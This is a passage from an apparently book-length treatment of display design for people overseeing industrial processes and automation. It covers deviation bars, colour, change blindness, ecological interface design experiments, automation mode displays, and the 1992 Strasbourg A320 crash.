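Recent history should appear next to the current value. A pressure of 62 in a normal range of 50 to 70 might have been steady all day or climbed from 52 in the last ten minutes. The slope of a line chart shows the overseer which happened. For the leaking tank, plotting the expected rise next to the measured one would have exposed the leak.

Designers have to choose a chart's time span to suit the faults it should reveal. A chart of the last five minutes will look flat during a leak that takes six hours to matter, so slow processes may need two charts with different spans. It's usually better to fix the vertical scale too. If software adjusts the scale to fit the data, a trivial fluctuation looks serious when readings are otherwise steady and becomes invisible after one large spike.

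When an overseer needs to know the difference between two values, the display should show the difference itself. Cleveland and McGill discuss a chart in which William Playfair drew England's imports from the East Indies and its exports to them as two curves. Readers can follow either curve by its position, but to read the trade balance they have to judge the vertical gap between two sloping lines, which is a judgement of length. A chart that draws a flow and its target as two curves has the same weakness. If the designer plots the flow minus its target around a horizontal zero line, the overseer can judge the difference by position.

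Deviations need a common scale if several of them share a chart. One option is to divide each deviation by the amount allowed:

$$d = \frac{x - s}{L},$$

where $x$ is the measured value, $s$ the set point (the value that the controller is trying to maintain) and $L$ the largest acceptable deviation. Every variable is then acceptable between −1 and 1, whatever its units. If a flow should be 80 litres a second, give or take 4, a flow of 72 gives $d = -2$, or twice the permitted shortfall. The chart no longer contains the flow itself, so the display should give that figure as well.

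Regulators already know these forms. The NRC's *Reviewing the Safety Parameter Display System* (1984), guidance on a type of summary display for nuclear control rooms, illustrates normal conditions with simple bars, deviation bars and a circular profile. The current guidelines are *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026), the fourth revision of NUREG-0700. NRC staff use them to evaluate the displays and controls in nuclear plants, and this revision makes only minor updates to the section on displays. The guidelines cover deviation bar charts, scales and colour, so designers of nuclear displays should check their details against them. Including a format in the guidelines doesn't prove that people detect faults faster with it.

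### Reserving strong colour for abnormal states

Colour is near the bottom of the ranking for showing amounts, but it is very good at making one item stand out from many. This only works if most of the screen is dull. A single red bar is obvious among forty grey ones but not among red pumps, green valves and yellow pipes.

Control rooms have often used colour in the second way. *Why Gray Backgrounds for DCS Operating Displays* (Bullemer, Reising and Laberge, 2011) describes early computer displays that offered eight colours on a black background. (A DCS, or distributed control system, is the set of computers that runs a large plant.) With so few colours, designers gave each one several meanings. Red might mean a closed valve, a stopped pump, a reading in alarm or a pipe carrying oxygen, and the operator had to work out which.

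Bullemer and colleagues argue for the light grey backgrounds recommended by the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, the industrial group they were writing for. Plants had dimmed their lights because of glare on the old curved screens, and people working twelve-hour shifts in the dark get sleepy. A light background suits a well-lit room, and operators' eyes do not have to adjust each time they look from the screen to a sheet of paper. More colours stand out against grey than against tan, green or blue, especially for people with colour vision deficiencies. White gives the sharpest text, but a white screen can be tiring if it is much brighter than the room.

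This argument rests on general findings about vision. It doesn't include a test of the same operators on the same faults with grey and black backgrounds, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Glare is also presumably less of a problem on modern flat screens.

Researchers have also tested whether ordinary equipment states need colour. *Evaluation of color in digital nuclear power plant control room displays* describes a conflict on this point between standards, good practice and the industry's conventions. Nuclear operators are used to colours that show whether a component is running or stopped. In work with the staff of a radioactive-waste control room in Arizona, keeping those colours brought no benefit and in some cases made performance worse. The researchers recommended minimal use of muted colour on overview displays and saturated colour for abnormal states. They also favoured using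 colour to distinguish flow paths, so their results don't support removing colour altogether. Bullemer and colleagues likewise reject displays drawn only in greys.

Colour should not be the only sign of a problem, because some overseers cannot distinguish the colour pairs commonly used. An abnormal value can also have a thicker outline or a different shape. The designer also has to decide what counts as abnormal. If a fifth of the screen is red during normal operation, either the limits are wrong or red no longer indicates a problem.

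### Changes that people overlook

An overseer may miss even a strong colour if it appears while they are looking elsewhere. People normally notice a change because it produces a flicker or movement that draws the eye. If something interrupts their view at the moment of the change, they don't see the flicker or movement, and they can then look straight at the altered scene without noticing the difference. Psychologists call this change blindness.

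In 1997, Ronald Rensink, Kevin O'Regan and James Clark measured how long people took to find a change in a photograph. They alternated the photograph with an altered copy, with a blank screen lasting less than a tenth of a second between them. People took about 11 seconds on average to find changes to minor parts of the scene, and about 5 seconds for changes to the parts viewers considered most important. Without the blank, they needed less than a second. The exact times don't carry over to control panels, but these viewers were better placed to notice changes than an overseer with other work, because they knew that something was changing and had nothing else to do.

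Monitoring displays contain many interruptions of this kind. The whole screen may blink when it refreshes, a message window may cover part of it, or the overseer may switch to another page and back. Designers can avoid some of these by redrawing only the values that have changed. They can also keep evidence of a change visible after it happens, for example by marking a new value until the overseer acknowledges it, or by showing the old value next to it. A history line also lets someone who looks a minute late see the step. If dozens of values change every minute, marking them all would make individual changes easy to miss again, so only changes that matter should be marked.

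### Drawing related values together

Many faults show up only in the relation between several values, so designers also have to decide how to arrange those values. An emergent feature is a visible property, such as symmetry or a straight line, that appears only when people see the parts of a figure together.

Suppose a tank mixes equal flows of water at 30 °C and 50 °C, so the water leaving it should be at 40 °C. If the designer draws three bars and puts the outlet temperature in the middle, the tops of the bars form a straight line when the mixing is normal. If the outlet falls to 36 °C, the line bends, and the overseer can see this without arithmetic. If the outlet bar is on the right instead, the tops don't line up even when the mixing is normal, and the overseer has to calculate the average.

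Christopher Wickens and colleagues argued that values people have to combine should be close together on the display, and values they judge separately should be kept apart. They called this the proximity compatibility principle. Values can be close by being near each other on the screen or by sharing a colour, a format or a single shape. In an early experiment on the principle, people saw two numbers, each shown as a bar or as a written word such as "nine". They were better at deciding whether the sum was at least 5 when both numbers had the same format, and best at judging each number separately when one was a bar and the other a word.

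Wickens and colleagues favoured showing related values as a single object, such as a triangle whose shape depends on three readings. Some of their experiments supported this. In one, people monitoring a system with several linked variables did better with an object display than with separate bars. These results seemed to favour shapes in general.

Other researchers suspected that the bars in those comparisons had been badly arranged. Buttigieg, Sanderson and Flach (1988), in *Object vs Separate Displays for Process Failure Detection*, compared a triangle display that had outperformed bar graphs in earlier research with bars that formed a strong emergent feature. The feature corresponded to the relation that held while the process was working normally, and this time the bars did better. Sanderson, Flach and colleagues (1989), in *Object Displays Do Not Always Support Better Integrated Task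 Performance*, found the same in two studies. They could not replicate or generalise the earlier advantage of object displays, and concluded that it appears only under limited conditions.

Emergent features don't fully explain how well a display works. Sanderson, Haskell and Flach, in *The Complex Role of Perceptual Organization in Visual Display Design Theory*, expected people to detect failures best with a display whose emergent feature matched the mathematics of the task. In their first experiment, the displays made no difference to speed or accuracy, possibly because people hadn't discovered what the feature meant. In the second, the researchers explained the feature and how to use it. Speed then differed between displays, but people were not fastest with the display whose feature matched the task.

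The evidence against a general preference for shapes is therefore stronger than the evidence for any theory that would replace it. A designer can reasonably start with bars, arrange them so that a normal state forms a simple pattern, and tell overseers what the pattern means. The designer would then need to test whether the display helps a particular crew.

### Four pumps drawn three ways

An invented example with four pumps shows how much the choice of form affects which faults an overseer can see. Pumps A, B, C and D have set points of 40, 60, 80 and 50 litres a second, and deviations of up to 3 percent are normal. The designer considers three displays:

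- Digits give each flow next to its set point, such as "72 / 80".
- Deviation bars rise or fall from a common zero line, according to the percentage by which each flow is above or below its set point. A grey band marks the normal 3 percent.
- A polygon has four arms, with A at the top, B on the right, C at the bottom and D on the left. Each arm's length is the flow as a share of its set point, and lines join the ends. When all four pumps are on target, the figure is a square standing on one corner.

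| Fault | Flows at A, B, C, D | Digits | Deviation bars | Polygon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump C is worn | 40, 60, 72, 50 | Visible after comparing 72 with 80 | C's bar hangs well below the band | C's corner moves in and the figure is lopsided |
| A blockage restricts all four pumps | 36, 54, 72, 45 | Visible after four comparisons | All four bars hang equally low | Still a perfect square, but smaller |
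| A and C lose power from a shared supply | 36, 60, 72, 50 | Visible, but nothing links A with C | The first and third bars hang low | The square flattens into a lozenge |
| Someone enters 60 instead of 80 as C's set point | 40, 60, 60, 50 | Visible to anyone who knows that C should run at 80 | Everything looks normal | Everything looks normal |

The polygon is at its weakest when all four pumps lose 10 percent, because its emergent feature is symmetry and the fault leaves that intact. The overseer has to notice a change in size instead. If the arms have lengths $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, the area of the figure is

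$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a + c)(b + d),$$

so it falls to 81 percent of its normal value. At an exponent of 0.7 it would look about 86 percent as large, and without the old square beside it few people would be sure that it had shrunk. A faint outline of the normal square solves most of this problem, since the overseer can then see a gap along every side.

The polygon works best when A and C lose power together. They are opposite each other, so losing both gives the polygon a distinctive shape that an operator could learn to associate with the shared supply. The deviation bars contain the same information, but an unaffected pump's bar separates the two low ones. Moving C's bar next to A's would make the pair just as obvious, so the advantage comes from the arrangement rather than the polygon itself.

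The scale also strongly affects how visible a change is. If the centre of the polygon stands for 80 percent of the set point instead of zero, a 10 percent loss in every pump is easy to see because it halves each arm and leaves only a quarter of the area. But a harmless fluctuation of 1 percent moves a corner by 5 percent of the arm's length, and any pump below 80 percent is off the scale. Designers of deviation bars face the same choice when they decide how many millimetres should represent 1 percent.

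Neither drawing reveals that the set point is wrong, because both depend entirely on it. Pump C matches its set point, so its deviation is zero. The mistake is visible only in the digits, and only to someone who remembers the usual figure. Marking the normal range for the set point would let a newcomer see the mistake too.

For these pumps, deviation bars with the digits underneath are probably the best starting point. They make each loss easy to see and put the four deviations on a common scale, where people judge differences most accurately. But all three displays would look normal if C's flow meter froze at 80 while the real flow fell. A short history line under each bar would give the overseer a chance to catch this, because real flows always fluctuate a little and the line from a frozen meter is perfectly flat.

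## Drawing the relations that must hold: ecological interface design

Deviation bars compare each flow with its own set point, so they would look normal if a tank leaked while its inflow and outflow were both on target. To reveal the leak, a display has to show the relation between the two flows and the level. Ecological interface design, which Vicente and Rasmussen developed for process control, is a method for finding and drawing such relations. The designer uses the abstraction hierarchy to identify the constraints of the work domain (the process or surroundings on which the system acts), then gives each constraint a visible form that changes when the constraint breaks.

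The word "ecological" refers to the psychology of James Gibson. Mulder, Borst and van Paassen explain in *Designing for Situation Awareness* that Gibson studied how people directly perceive what their surroundings allow them to do. Someone who finds a pile of wood on a beach may see a fire, a raft or a shelter in it, depending on what they need. People can't see a reactor's energy balance in this way, so the display has to make it visible.

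### Skills, rules and knowledge

The method's advice on visual form comes from a taxonomy by Jens Rasmussen, which distinguishes three ways of using information:

- Skill-based behaviour is practised movement that needs little conscious thought, such as steering a car round a bend. The person responds continuously to positions and movements, which Rasmussen called signals.
- Rule-based behaviour is a learned response to a familiar cue, or sign. An operator who sees the low-level light come on and opens the inlet valve is following a rule.
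- Knowledge-based behaviour is reasoning from an understanding of how something works. The person treats the information as symbols that stand for parts of the process, for example to work out where missing water could have gone.

The same reading can serve all three. An operator might watch a level marker while nudging a valve, open the valve because the marker has dropped below a line, or compare the marker's movement with the flows to find a leak.

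Skills and rules depend on perception, which is fast and takes little effort. Reasoning is slow, and it goes wrong more often because people can hold only a few things in mind at once. But skills and rules work only in familiar situations, so people have to reason when something new happens.

Vicente and Rasmussen describe an experiment by Egon Brunswik in which people judged sizes either by eye or by arithmetic. Those who used arithmetic were more likely to get exactly the right answer, but their answers varied more than ten times as much as judgements by eye, which were seldom exact but always close. When a person is overseeing a system, one large error may do more harm than many small ones.

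People also prefer perception when they have the choice. Gary Klein studied more than 100 difficult decisions in firefighting, military operations and engineering design, and found that experts often recognised what to do without comparing alternatives, even though the events were out of the ordinary. This preference causes trouble when a display is misleading. In an experiment by Erik Hollnagel, control engineers tended to treat a process as if its parts were physically arranged as shown on the screen. Operators also tend to treat two subsystems as independent if the display shows no link between them, especially if they are far apart on the screen.

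Vicente and Rasmussen conclude that a display should never force people to reason about something they could see, and should help them when they do have to reason. They don't claim that perception is always better. Operators' experience and the difficulty of the task also affect how they respond, so a designer can't guarantee that a good display will spare operators from having to reason.

### The three design principles

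Each kind of behaviour leads to one principle:

1. To support skills, let operators act directly on the display, for example by dragging a bar instead of typing a command. Small visual elements should combine into larger ones in the way that small movements combine into a practised routine. Experienced musicians do something similar when they read a group of notes as a unit and play it as one movement.
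2. To support rules, give each constraint its own cue, and make sure that the cue always means the same thing.
3. To support reasoning, show the work domain as an abstraction hierarchy, so that operators can trace causes and effects on the screen without having to remember them all.

The pressurizer level at Three Mile Island broke the second principle because a high reading could mean either that the cooling system was full or that it contained pockets of steam. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an alternative, Beltracchi's overview display, which plots the temperature and entropy of the plant's water and steam. Entropy is a property engineers use to follow how a plant turns heat into work. The boundary at which water boils is a fixed curve on this plot, so an operator can see whether the coolant has reached it.

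Such a cue still works in situations the operator has never met, because it depends on physics and not on past experience of the plant. The operator can react to a familiar sign and get the benefit of correct reasoning. This is probably the method's main appeal, but it holds only for constraints the designer has found and drawn.

### The leaking tank as a picture

The display for DURESS, the simulated plant that heats water, draws a mass balance as two bars and a line. The same figure can show the leak in the earlier example, where a tank with a floor area of 2 square metres took in 8 litres a second and let out 6. Its level should have risen by 60 millimetres a minute but rose by only 30.

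The designer draws the inflow as a horizontal bar at the top of the tank and the outflow as a horizontal bar at the bottom. Both start from the same left edge and use the same scale, say 10 millimetres of screen for each litre a second. The bars are then 80 and 60 millimetres long. A solid line joins their right-hand ends. When the flows are equal the line is vertical, and when more water enters than leaves, its top leans out to the right. With $s$ as the scale, the horizontal distance between the line's two ends is

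$$x = s\,(q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}}),$$

and by the mass balance the level in a tank of floor area $A$ should change at the rate

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \frac{x}{sA}.$$

The slope of the line therefore predicts how the level should move. For this tank, every 10 millimetres of lean predicts a rise of 30 millimetres a minute. A 20-millimetre lean beside a falling level would look wrong at once.

The level in the leaking tank is still rising, but more slowly than it should, and few people would notice that by eye. A second, dashed line makes the difference visible. It starts at the end of the inflow bar and slants according to how fast the level is measured to be changing, so its lower end shows the total amount of water leaving the tank. If water leaves only through the outflow pipe, the two lines coincide.

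| Situation | Lean of solid line | Lean of dashed line | Gap at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 litres a second in and out, level steady | 0 mm | 0 mm | None |
| 8 in, 6 out, no leak | 20 mm | 20 mm | None |
| 8 in, 6 out, leak of 1 litre a second | 20 mm | 10 mm | 10 mm |
| 8 in, 6 out, leak of 2 litres a second | 20 mm | 0 mm | 20 mm |
| No leak, but the outflow meter shows 6 when 7 are leaving | 20 mm | 10 mm | 10 mm |

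The display now shows the missing litre as a 10-millimetre gap between two lines that should meet. The normal instrument error over one minute was about 0.2 litres a second, so a grey band extending 2 millimetres either side of the end of the outflow bar would show the overseer which gaps to ignore.

The figure supports all three kinds of behaviour. An operator can drag the end of the outflow bar to adjust the valve. Anyone can learn the rule that a gap outside the grey band calls for a check. To find the cause of a gap, an operator can trace the balance back to the two flows, and each flow back to the valves and pumps that produce it. This step is necessary because a leak and a faulty outflow meter produce the same picture.

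### Tests on simulated plants

The first experiment that Vicente and Rasmussen report used DURESS to compare two displays. One showed only the component settings and the values that the operator had to keep on target. The ecological display also showed the flows and stores of mass and energy at the higher levels of the hierarchy.

Participants watched the plant run for 25 to 30 seconds, then diagnosed its condition and recalled the final values. In some trials the plant worked normally, in others it had a single fault, and in others its values changed in ways that broke the laws of physics. Participants had one session to get used to each display but received no training in diagnosis and no feedback. The experimenters did not tell them which faults to expect or how often, because they wanted the events to be unfamiliar, so that people could deal with them only by reasoning.

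Diagnosis was more accurate with the ecological display, but mainly among people who knew the theory behind such processes. The difference was small for novices, so the display can't substitute for knowledge. Diagnostic accuracy also correlated with memory for higher-level values, such as energy flows, but not significantly with memory for component settings.

Half a minute of watching reveals little about people who will use a display for years. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance*, a study by Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente, followed people for six months as they used DURESS II, an interactive version of the plant. One display followed the ecological principles and the other was a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments. Participants started the plant up, adjusted it, shut it down and dealt with routine and unusual faults. A later review of studies comparing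 ecological and conventional displays lists work by Christoffersen and colleagues among the promising results for ecological ones. The study's main strength is its long practice period, because an advantage that lasted only until people had learned the conventional display would hardly justify a new control room.

For evidence closer to real operation, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, tested six licensed crews at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. The crews came from a plant identical to the simulated one, a 1,200-megawatt boiling water reactor. The researchers had designed ecological displays only for the turbine side, so they analysed only the performance of the operator responsible for it. Each crew used three types of display:

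- Traditional displays were computer versions of the plant's original wall panels.
- Advanced displays kept the same plant diagrams and added small trend charts and some figures that combined several values.
- Ecological displays followed the method, with traditional ones available for the rest of the plant.

The plant's procedures covered the faults in three scenarios but not in three others. The researchers divided each scenario at the first alarm to separate noticing a problem from dealing with it. Plant experts had decided beforehand what a good response would be, and one expert watched each run and awarded points accordingly.

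The researchers expected the ecological displays to help generally, and most of all with faults that the procedures did not cover. Operators did markedly better with them when monitoring for unanticipated events, but no differently in the other conditions. Burns, Jamieson and colleagues found a similar pattern in the operators' situation awareness, or how well they understood what was happening. The ecological displays had an advantage only when operators could not rely on procedures.

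This makes sense if a good procedure already tells the operator what to look at. It also means that a test that uses only familiar faults could show no benefit from an ecological display, because it wouldn't test what the display is for. The benefit came before the first alarm, when an overseer depends most on the display to notice anything.

The two sets of results come from the same experiment, so they don't count as independent confirmation. Each of the six operators completed six scenarios, one for each combination of three displays and two types of fault. The expert who scored them could presumably see which display was in use. The faults were unanticipated only in the sense that the crews didn't expect them and their procedures didn't cover them, since somebody had to program them into the simulator.

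Lau and colleagues regarded an earlier study by Jamieson as the most representative of industry until then. Jamieson tested an ecological display for a petrochemical process with licensed operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant. The results agreed with many of the laboratory findings, so the benefits are less likely to be peculiar to the laboratory task of heating water in two small reservoirs.

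### Added information and better drawing

The ecological display in the first DURESS experiment showed more information than the display it was compared with, so its advantage could have come from the extra values alone. If so, a designer might get the same result by adding a few rows of numbers to an ordinary screen.

Vicente and Rasmussen accept that the added information accounts for at least part of the advantage, and they cite the random trials as evidence. The ecological display had the same visual form in all trials, but people remembered the values much less well when the plant obeyed no physical laws, so a more attractive layout can't explain the difference. They see the result as support for the method, because the abstraction hierarchy led the designers to include those values. The experiment doesn't show how much the bars and lines contributed.

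An experiment by Burns in 2000 comes closer to separating the two. *Ecological interface design* (Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues, 2017), an article mainly about air traffic control, describes how she varied how close together related items appeared on the screen and in time. People diagnosed sensor failures fastest and most accurately with the most integrated display, even though it contained no more data than the others, but they detected the failures fastest with a display that had little integration.

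Arrangement therefore matters even when the information stays the same, but it may help people explain a fault more than notice one. An overseer who glances at the screen between other jobs must notice a fault before explaining it. A sensible compromise is to put a plain deviation bar for each important constraint on the overview and the full figure behind it. The participants were university students and the plant was a simulated fossil fuel power station, so the comparison is worth repeating with professional operators.

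### Complicated pictures and expensive analysis

People who see an ecological display for the first time often find it crowded. These displays are for complex work and reflect its complexity. Mulder and colleagues describe them as made by experts for experts, and say it is a common misconception that they are simple and quickly turn novices into experts.

Vicente and Rasmussen set out the general problem of interface design by citing the law of requisite variety, a principle from control theory which holds that complex systems need complex controllers. The principle can also be used to answer complaints that a display is crowded. Simplifying the display does not simplify the plant, so the designer, the automation or the operator still has to deal with whatever is left out. This is a good reason not to remove a constraint that matters, but it does not excuse clutter caused by poor design.

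The name also causes misunderstandings. *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?* (2018), by a contributor to the method, rejects the question in its title and presents four displays that came from the same approach but have no common form. The method is a way of exploring a work domain to find useful representations, so copying the bars and sloping line from DURESS onto another system would misapply it. Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek (2014), in *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, expect the word "ecological" to become redundant as designers concentrate on supporting productive thinking.

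The label "ecological interface design" also doesn't reliably indicate what designers did. *Ecological interface design two decades on* reviews applications since 1992 and finds that they vary in how they use the method's two basic components, the abstraction hierarchy and Rasmussen's taxonomy. A good or bad result from one of these displays may therefore be weak evidence about the full method.

The effort that ecological interface design requires is a harder objection to answer. Mulder and colleagues, who have used the approach on many aviation displays, call it difficult and sometimes tedious, and say that it easily fails. They spent several years finding a useful way to represent how aircraft stay clear of one another. They suggest that the approach may suit engineers better than human factors specialists, because most of the work lies in understanding the physical process rather than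 the person watching it.

Vicente and Rasmussen's account of control rooms contains a partial answer. Operators use a control room display for years, so they have time to learn a difficult one. The display serves a single plant, and the owner can spread the cost of the analysis over the plant's life. This answer is much weaker when the system changes every few months or when many people use the display only occasionally.

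### When the instruments are wrong

An ecological display combines sensor readings into a convincing picture, so a faulty sensor could produce a picture that is convincing but false. Vicente and Rasmussen left it to later experiments to show how well people cope with imperfect readings.

Reising and Sanderson tested the objection that people will simply believe the picture in 2004. They compared an ecological display with a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments, each with a minimal and a maximal set of sensors. People diagnosed failures best with the ecological display and the maximal set. A later comparison by St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente also gave promising results for ecological displays. The evidence therefore does not support the objection, provided that the display has enough independent readings.

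The tank shows why the number of sensors matters. Suppose the owner saves money by leaving out the outflow meter, and the software calculates the outflow from the inflow and the movement of the level:

$$q_{\text{out}} = q_{\text{in}} - A\frac{dh}{dt}.$$

The mass balance now holds by definition. In the leaking tank, the software would report an outflow of 7 litres a second, the two lines would coincide and the display would not show the leak. The figure would look the same as one from a real meter. Before drawing a constraint, the designer has to check that the values in it could violate it.

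Borst and colleagues conclude from the earlier studies that an ecological display's vulnerability to bad sensors depends on how completely it represents the hierarchy and the links between its levels, and is not inherent to this type of display. Ham and Yoon's 2001 experiment supports the claim about links. They compared three ecological displays for a nuclear plant's cooling system and found that people detected faults better when the display explicitly showed how one level served the next.

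### Air traffic advice that rests on a false position

In most of these experiments, people controlled the process themselves. Borst and colleagues wanted to know whether an ecological display would also help someone supervising automation recognise that its advice is based on bad data.

In air traffic control, aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. One ecological display draws a ring around a selected aircraft to show the headings and speeds at which it can fly. Triangles inside the ring mark the combinations of heading and speed that would bring it too close to another aircraft. A line shows its present heading and speed. If the tip of the line lies inside a triangle, the two aircraft are on course for a conflict.

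The aircraft symbols on the main screen came from radar, but the triangles depended on the aircraft broadcasting their own positions. In the scenarios with a fault, one aircraft reported a position 7.5 nautical miles behind where the radar showed it. This shifted its triangle and left a gap that looked safe but would have led to a conflict. A supervisor could find the error by noticing that the triangle did not line up with the aircraft's symbol. The researchers calculated that the mismatch would be too small to see beyond about 50 nautical miles.

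Sixteen students and staff at Delft University of Technology took part. They already knew the diagram, but none had professional experience of air traffic control. Eight used a version that made the links between levels explicit. Clicking on a triangle highlighted the aircraft that caused it, and pointing at an aircraft highlighted its triangle. The other eight had to match triangles to aircraft by the triangles' shape and direction. Both groups used the ecological diagram, so the experiment didn't compare either version with an ordinary radar screen.

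Each person supervised four scenarios, covering simple and complex traffic with and without the fault. The simulation ran at three times normal speed with about 11 aircraft in view. In each scenario, the automation gave four pieces of advice and carried out each one unless the person rejected it within 30 seconds. With the fault present, three of the four pieces of advice were wrong. The researchers mixed in three more scenarios without advice so that faults would seem rarer.

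Participants knew that position errors could occur, and they thought aloud as they worked. A diagnosis counted as correct only if the participant identified the faulty aircraft and explained that its reported position lagged behind the radar. Participants with explicit links made correct diagnoses significantly more often in complex traffic ($p = 0.046$), but not in simple traffic.

Better diagnosis did not lead to much better decisions. Both groups accepted a good deal of wrong advice. The group with explicit links rejected more of it, but the difference was not statistically significant. One person in each group accepted every piece of wrong advice, and only three people rejected nearly all of it. Two of those three had explicit links and used them mostly by clicking on triangles, which is a quick way to find the aircraft behind a suspicious area. Most people with the links preferred to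 point at one aircraft after another.

The links also did not save time. When traffic was simple and a fault was present, people with the links took longer to respond and inspected more diagrams, contrary to the researchers' predictions.

This was partly because many participants did not want to supervise. They could steer an aircraft only after the automation had given advice about it, whether or not they accepted the advice. Ten of the sixteen used the buttons mainly to gain control and then carried out their own plan. The "accept" button was above the "reject" button and may have been more convenient. Accepting the advice was therefore a poor measure of believing it. A separate button for taking control would make use of the other two easier to interpret, both in the experiment and outside the laboratory.

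Borst and colleagues see a dilemma in ecological displays. Because such a display shows every safe course of action, it helps people judge advice but also shows them alternatives they may prefer. An operator who rejects sound advice for another safe route has not made an error, although the choice may inconvenience whoever planned the traffic. The positive finding on diagnosis is encouraging but tentative, because it was barely significant, came from two groups of eight, and was one of many comparisons.

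### Work governed by laws and by intentions

The evidence for ecological displays comes mostly from work governed by physical laws. Bennett and Flach (2019), in *Ecological Interface Design: Thirty-Plus Years of Refinement, Progress, and Potential*, reviewed the experiments and found that the method had been remarkably successful at improving performance in these law-driven domains. They also found that researchers had largely ignored intent-driven domains, where the important constraints come from what people want, and had seldom studied displays that use sound or touch. Both reviewers are proponents who have written a book on the method, which is a reason to discount their praise somewhat, but not to doubt the gaps they report, since these don't favour the method.

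A landing aircraft shows how much a physical law can offer a designer. Mulder and colleagues describe a pilot who is too high and too slow on the approach to a runway. Two separate instruments make this look like two problems. But an aircraft of mass $m$ at height $h$ and speed $v$ has the energy

$$E = mgh + \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2,$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose the pilot should be flying at 70 metres a second and is flying at 65. Regaining the lost speed takes the energy of a descent of

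$$\frac{70^2 - 65^2}{2 \times 9.81} \approx 34 \text{ metres}.$$

If the aircraft is also 34 metres too high, its total energy is exactly right. The pilot can then correct both errors by lowering the nose, apart from small losses to drag. A display that draws total energy and its two components can show this, and the researchers' laboratory has built one. The law holds for every pilot and every flight, so the designer can rely on it without knowing in advance what will go wrong.

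Air traffic control already combines physical constraints, such as how fast an aircraft can fly, with rules that people agreed on, such as the 5-mile separation. The ring of triangles shows both equally well because the rule is as precise as the physics. A company policy or a legal limit can be drawn the same way if someone has stated it clearly enough to check.

A constraint that exists only in somebody's mind is much harder to draw. Designers have built library search systems on ideas similar to those of ecological interface design, and Vicente and Rasmussen report that users responded very favourably to one of them. They treat this evidence as anecdotal, and it doesn't show whether users could notice when the system had gone wrong. A list of ten books on nuclear accidents may be what one reader needs but useless to another who wanted eyewitness accounts. No physical relation, such as a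 balance of flows, distinguishes the two cases, so the display could show that the search had failed only if it had a record of what the reader was looking for.

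## Showing what the automation is doing and what it will do next

An overseer can have a good picture of the process and still not know what will happen next, because the automation is also acting on it. Suppose a controller keeps the water in a tank at a fixed level by adjusting the inlet valve. The valve can supply up to 10 litres a second, and the outlet drains 6. If the tank starts to leak 1 litre a second, the controller raises the inflow to 7 and the level stays the same. The leak can grow to 4 litres a second before the level moves, and by then the inlet valve is fully open.

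A drawing of the mass balance would reveal this leak, but it would not show how long the controller can compensate for it. If the inflow $q_{\text{in}}$ has to rise at a rate $r$ to keep up, and its maximum is $q_{\max}$, the time left is

$$t = \frac{q_{\max} - q_{\text{in}}}{r}.$$

With an inflow of 9 litres a second that rises by 0.5 every hour, the overseer has two hours. The display therefore needs to include several facts about the automation itself:

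- Its mode, which is the setting that changes what the same input or reading means. The controller might be holding the level steady, filling the tank or waiting for manual commands.
- Its target, such as a level of 1.5 metres.
- Its next step and what will trigger it. For example, the controller might be due to close the inlet at 18:00 to flush a filter.
- The limit of its authority. This controller can open the inlet valve fully but has no control over the outlet.
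- How close it is to that limit, which here is 1 litre a second, or two hours.

*Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) lists many ways automation can fail even when its own hardware and program work. It can hide a broken component, as the tank's controller does. Two automatic systems can work against each other, or a system can enter a mode that the operators don't expect. Automation can also keep running in conditions it wasn't designed for.

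Designers sometimes hide automation on purpose. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, point out that "transparency" has two opposite meanings. In human factors it means that people can see into the automation, while in fields such as network design it means that they can see through it, as if it weren't there. Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic function, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down, and emails between its developers and the regulator show that they deliberately chose the second kind of transparency. After two fatal crashes, *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* described the case as a catastrophic failure of transparency. In the experiments on transparency, the word has the first meaning.

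### The crash near Strasbourg

Automation can also mislead people when its mode is displayed. On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter was approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud. It hit a mountain 10.5 nautical miles short of the runway, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. According to the Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the aircraft was descending at 3,300 feet a minute instead of the roughly 800 that the approach called for.

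The pilots set the descent on a panel with one knob and one window for two quantities. The window showed an angle in degrees in flight path angle mode and a rate in hundreds of feet a minute in vertical speed mode. The US Federal Aviation Administration's account, *Airbus A320-111*, explains that a descent of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet a minute as "-33". The letters that identified the mode were about a third of the size of the digits. A button in the middle of the panel switched between the modes, and an identical button beside the knob changed the units of altitude.

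The captain had worked out beforehand that the approach needed an angle of 3.3 degrees. The investigators concluded that the autopilot was almost certainly in vertical speed mode, and they considered two explanations quite probable. The captain may have believed that angle mode was on, because he had forgotten to change modes or had pressed the wrong button. Or he may have known that he was in vertical speed mode and mechanically entered the number he remembered. In both cases he would have set 33 instead of 3.3.

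The investigators favoured this explanation but did not prove it. They could not rule out an electronic fault, although they thought one unlikely. Incidents on other flights suggested that crews made this kind of mode mistake without noticing for some time about once every 100,000 flying hours, so the confusion was probably not unique to this crew.

About a minute passed between the start of the descent and the impact. Several instruments showed that something was wrong during that time:

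| Sign | What the pilots could see | Why they may have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | The name of the new mode on the main flight display, in a white box for ten seconds | They could read it only by looking almost straight at it |
| Target | Targets for heading, altitude and speed on the main display, but none for the descent | They had learned to check their settings on this display, and could not check this one |
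| Vertical speed | A needle stuck at the end of its scale, 2,000 feet a minute, in amber, with two digits for the actual rate | They may never have seen the amber warning before, and the digits needed decoding |
| Airspeed | An unusual increase | The captain extended the airbrakes 28 seconds before impact, apparently without asking why the speed was rising |
| Altitude | A rapid fall | They had to compare it with the minimum height for their distance, and the recordings contain no sign that they did |

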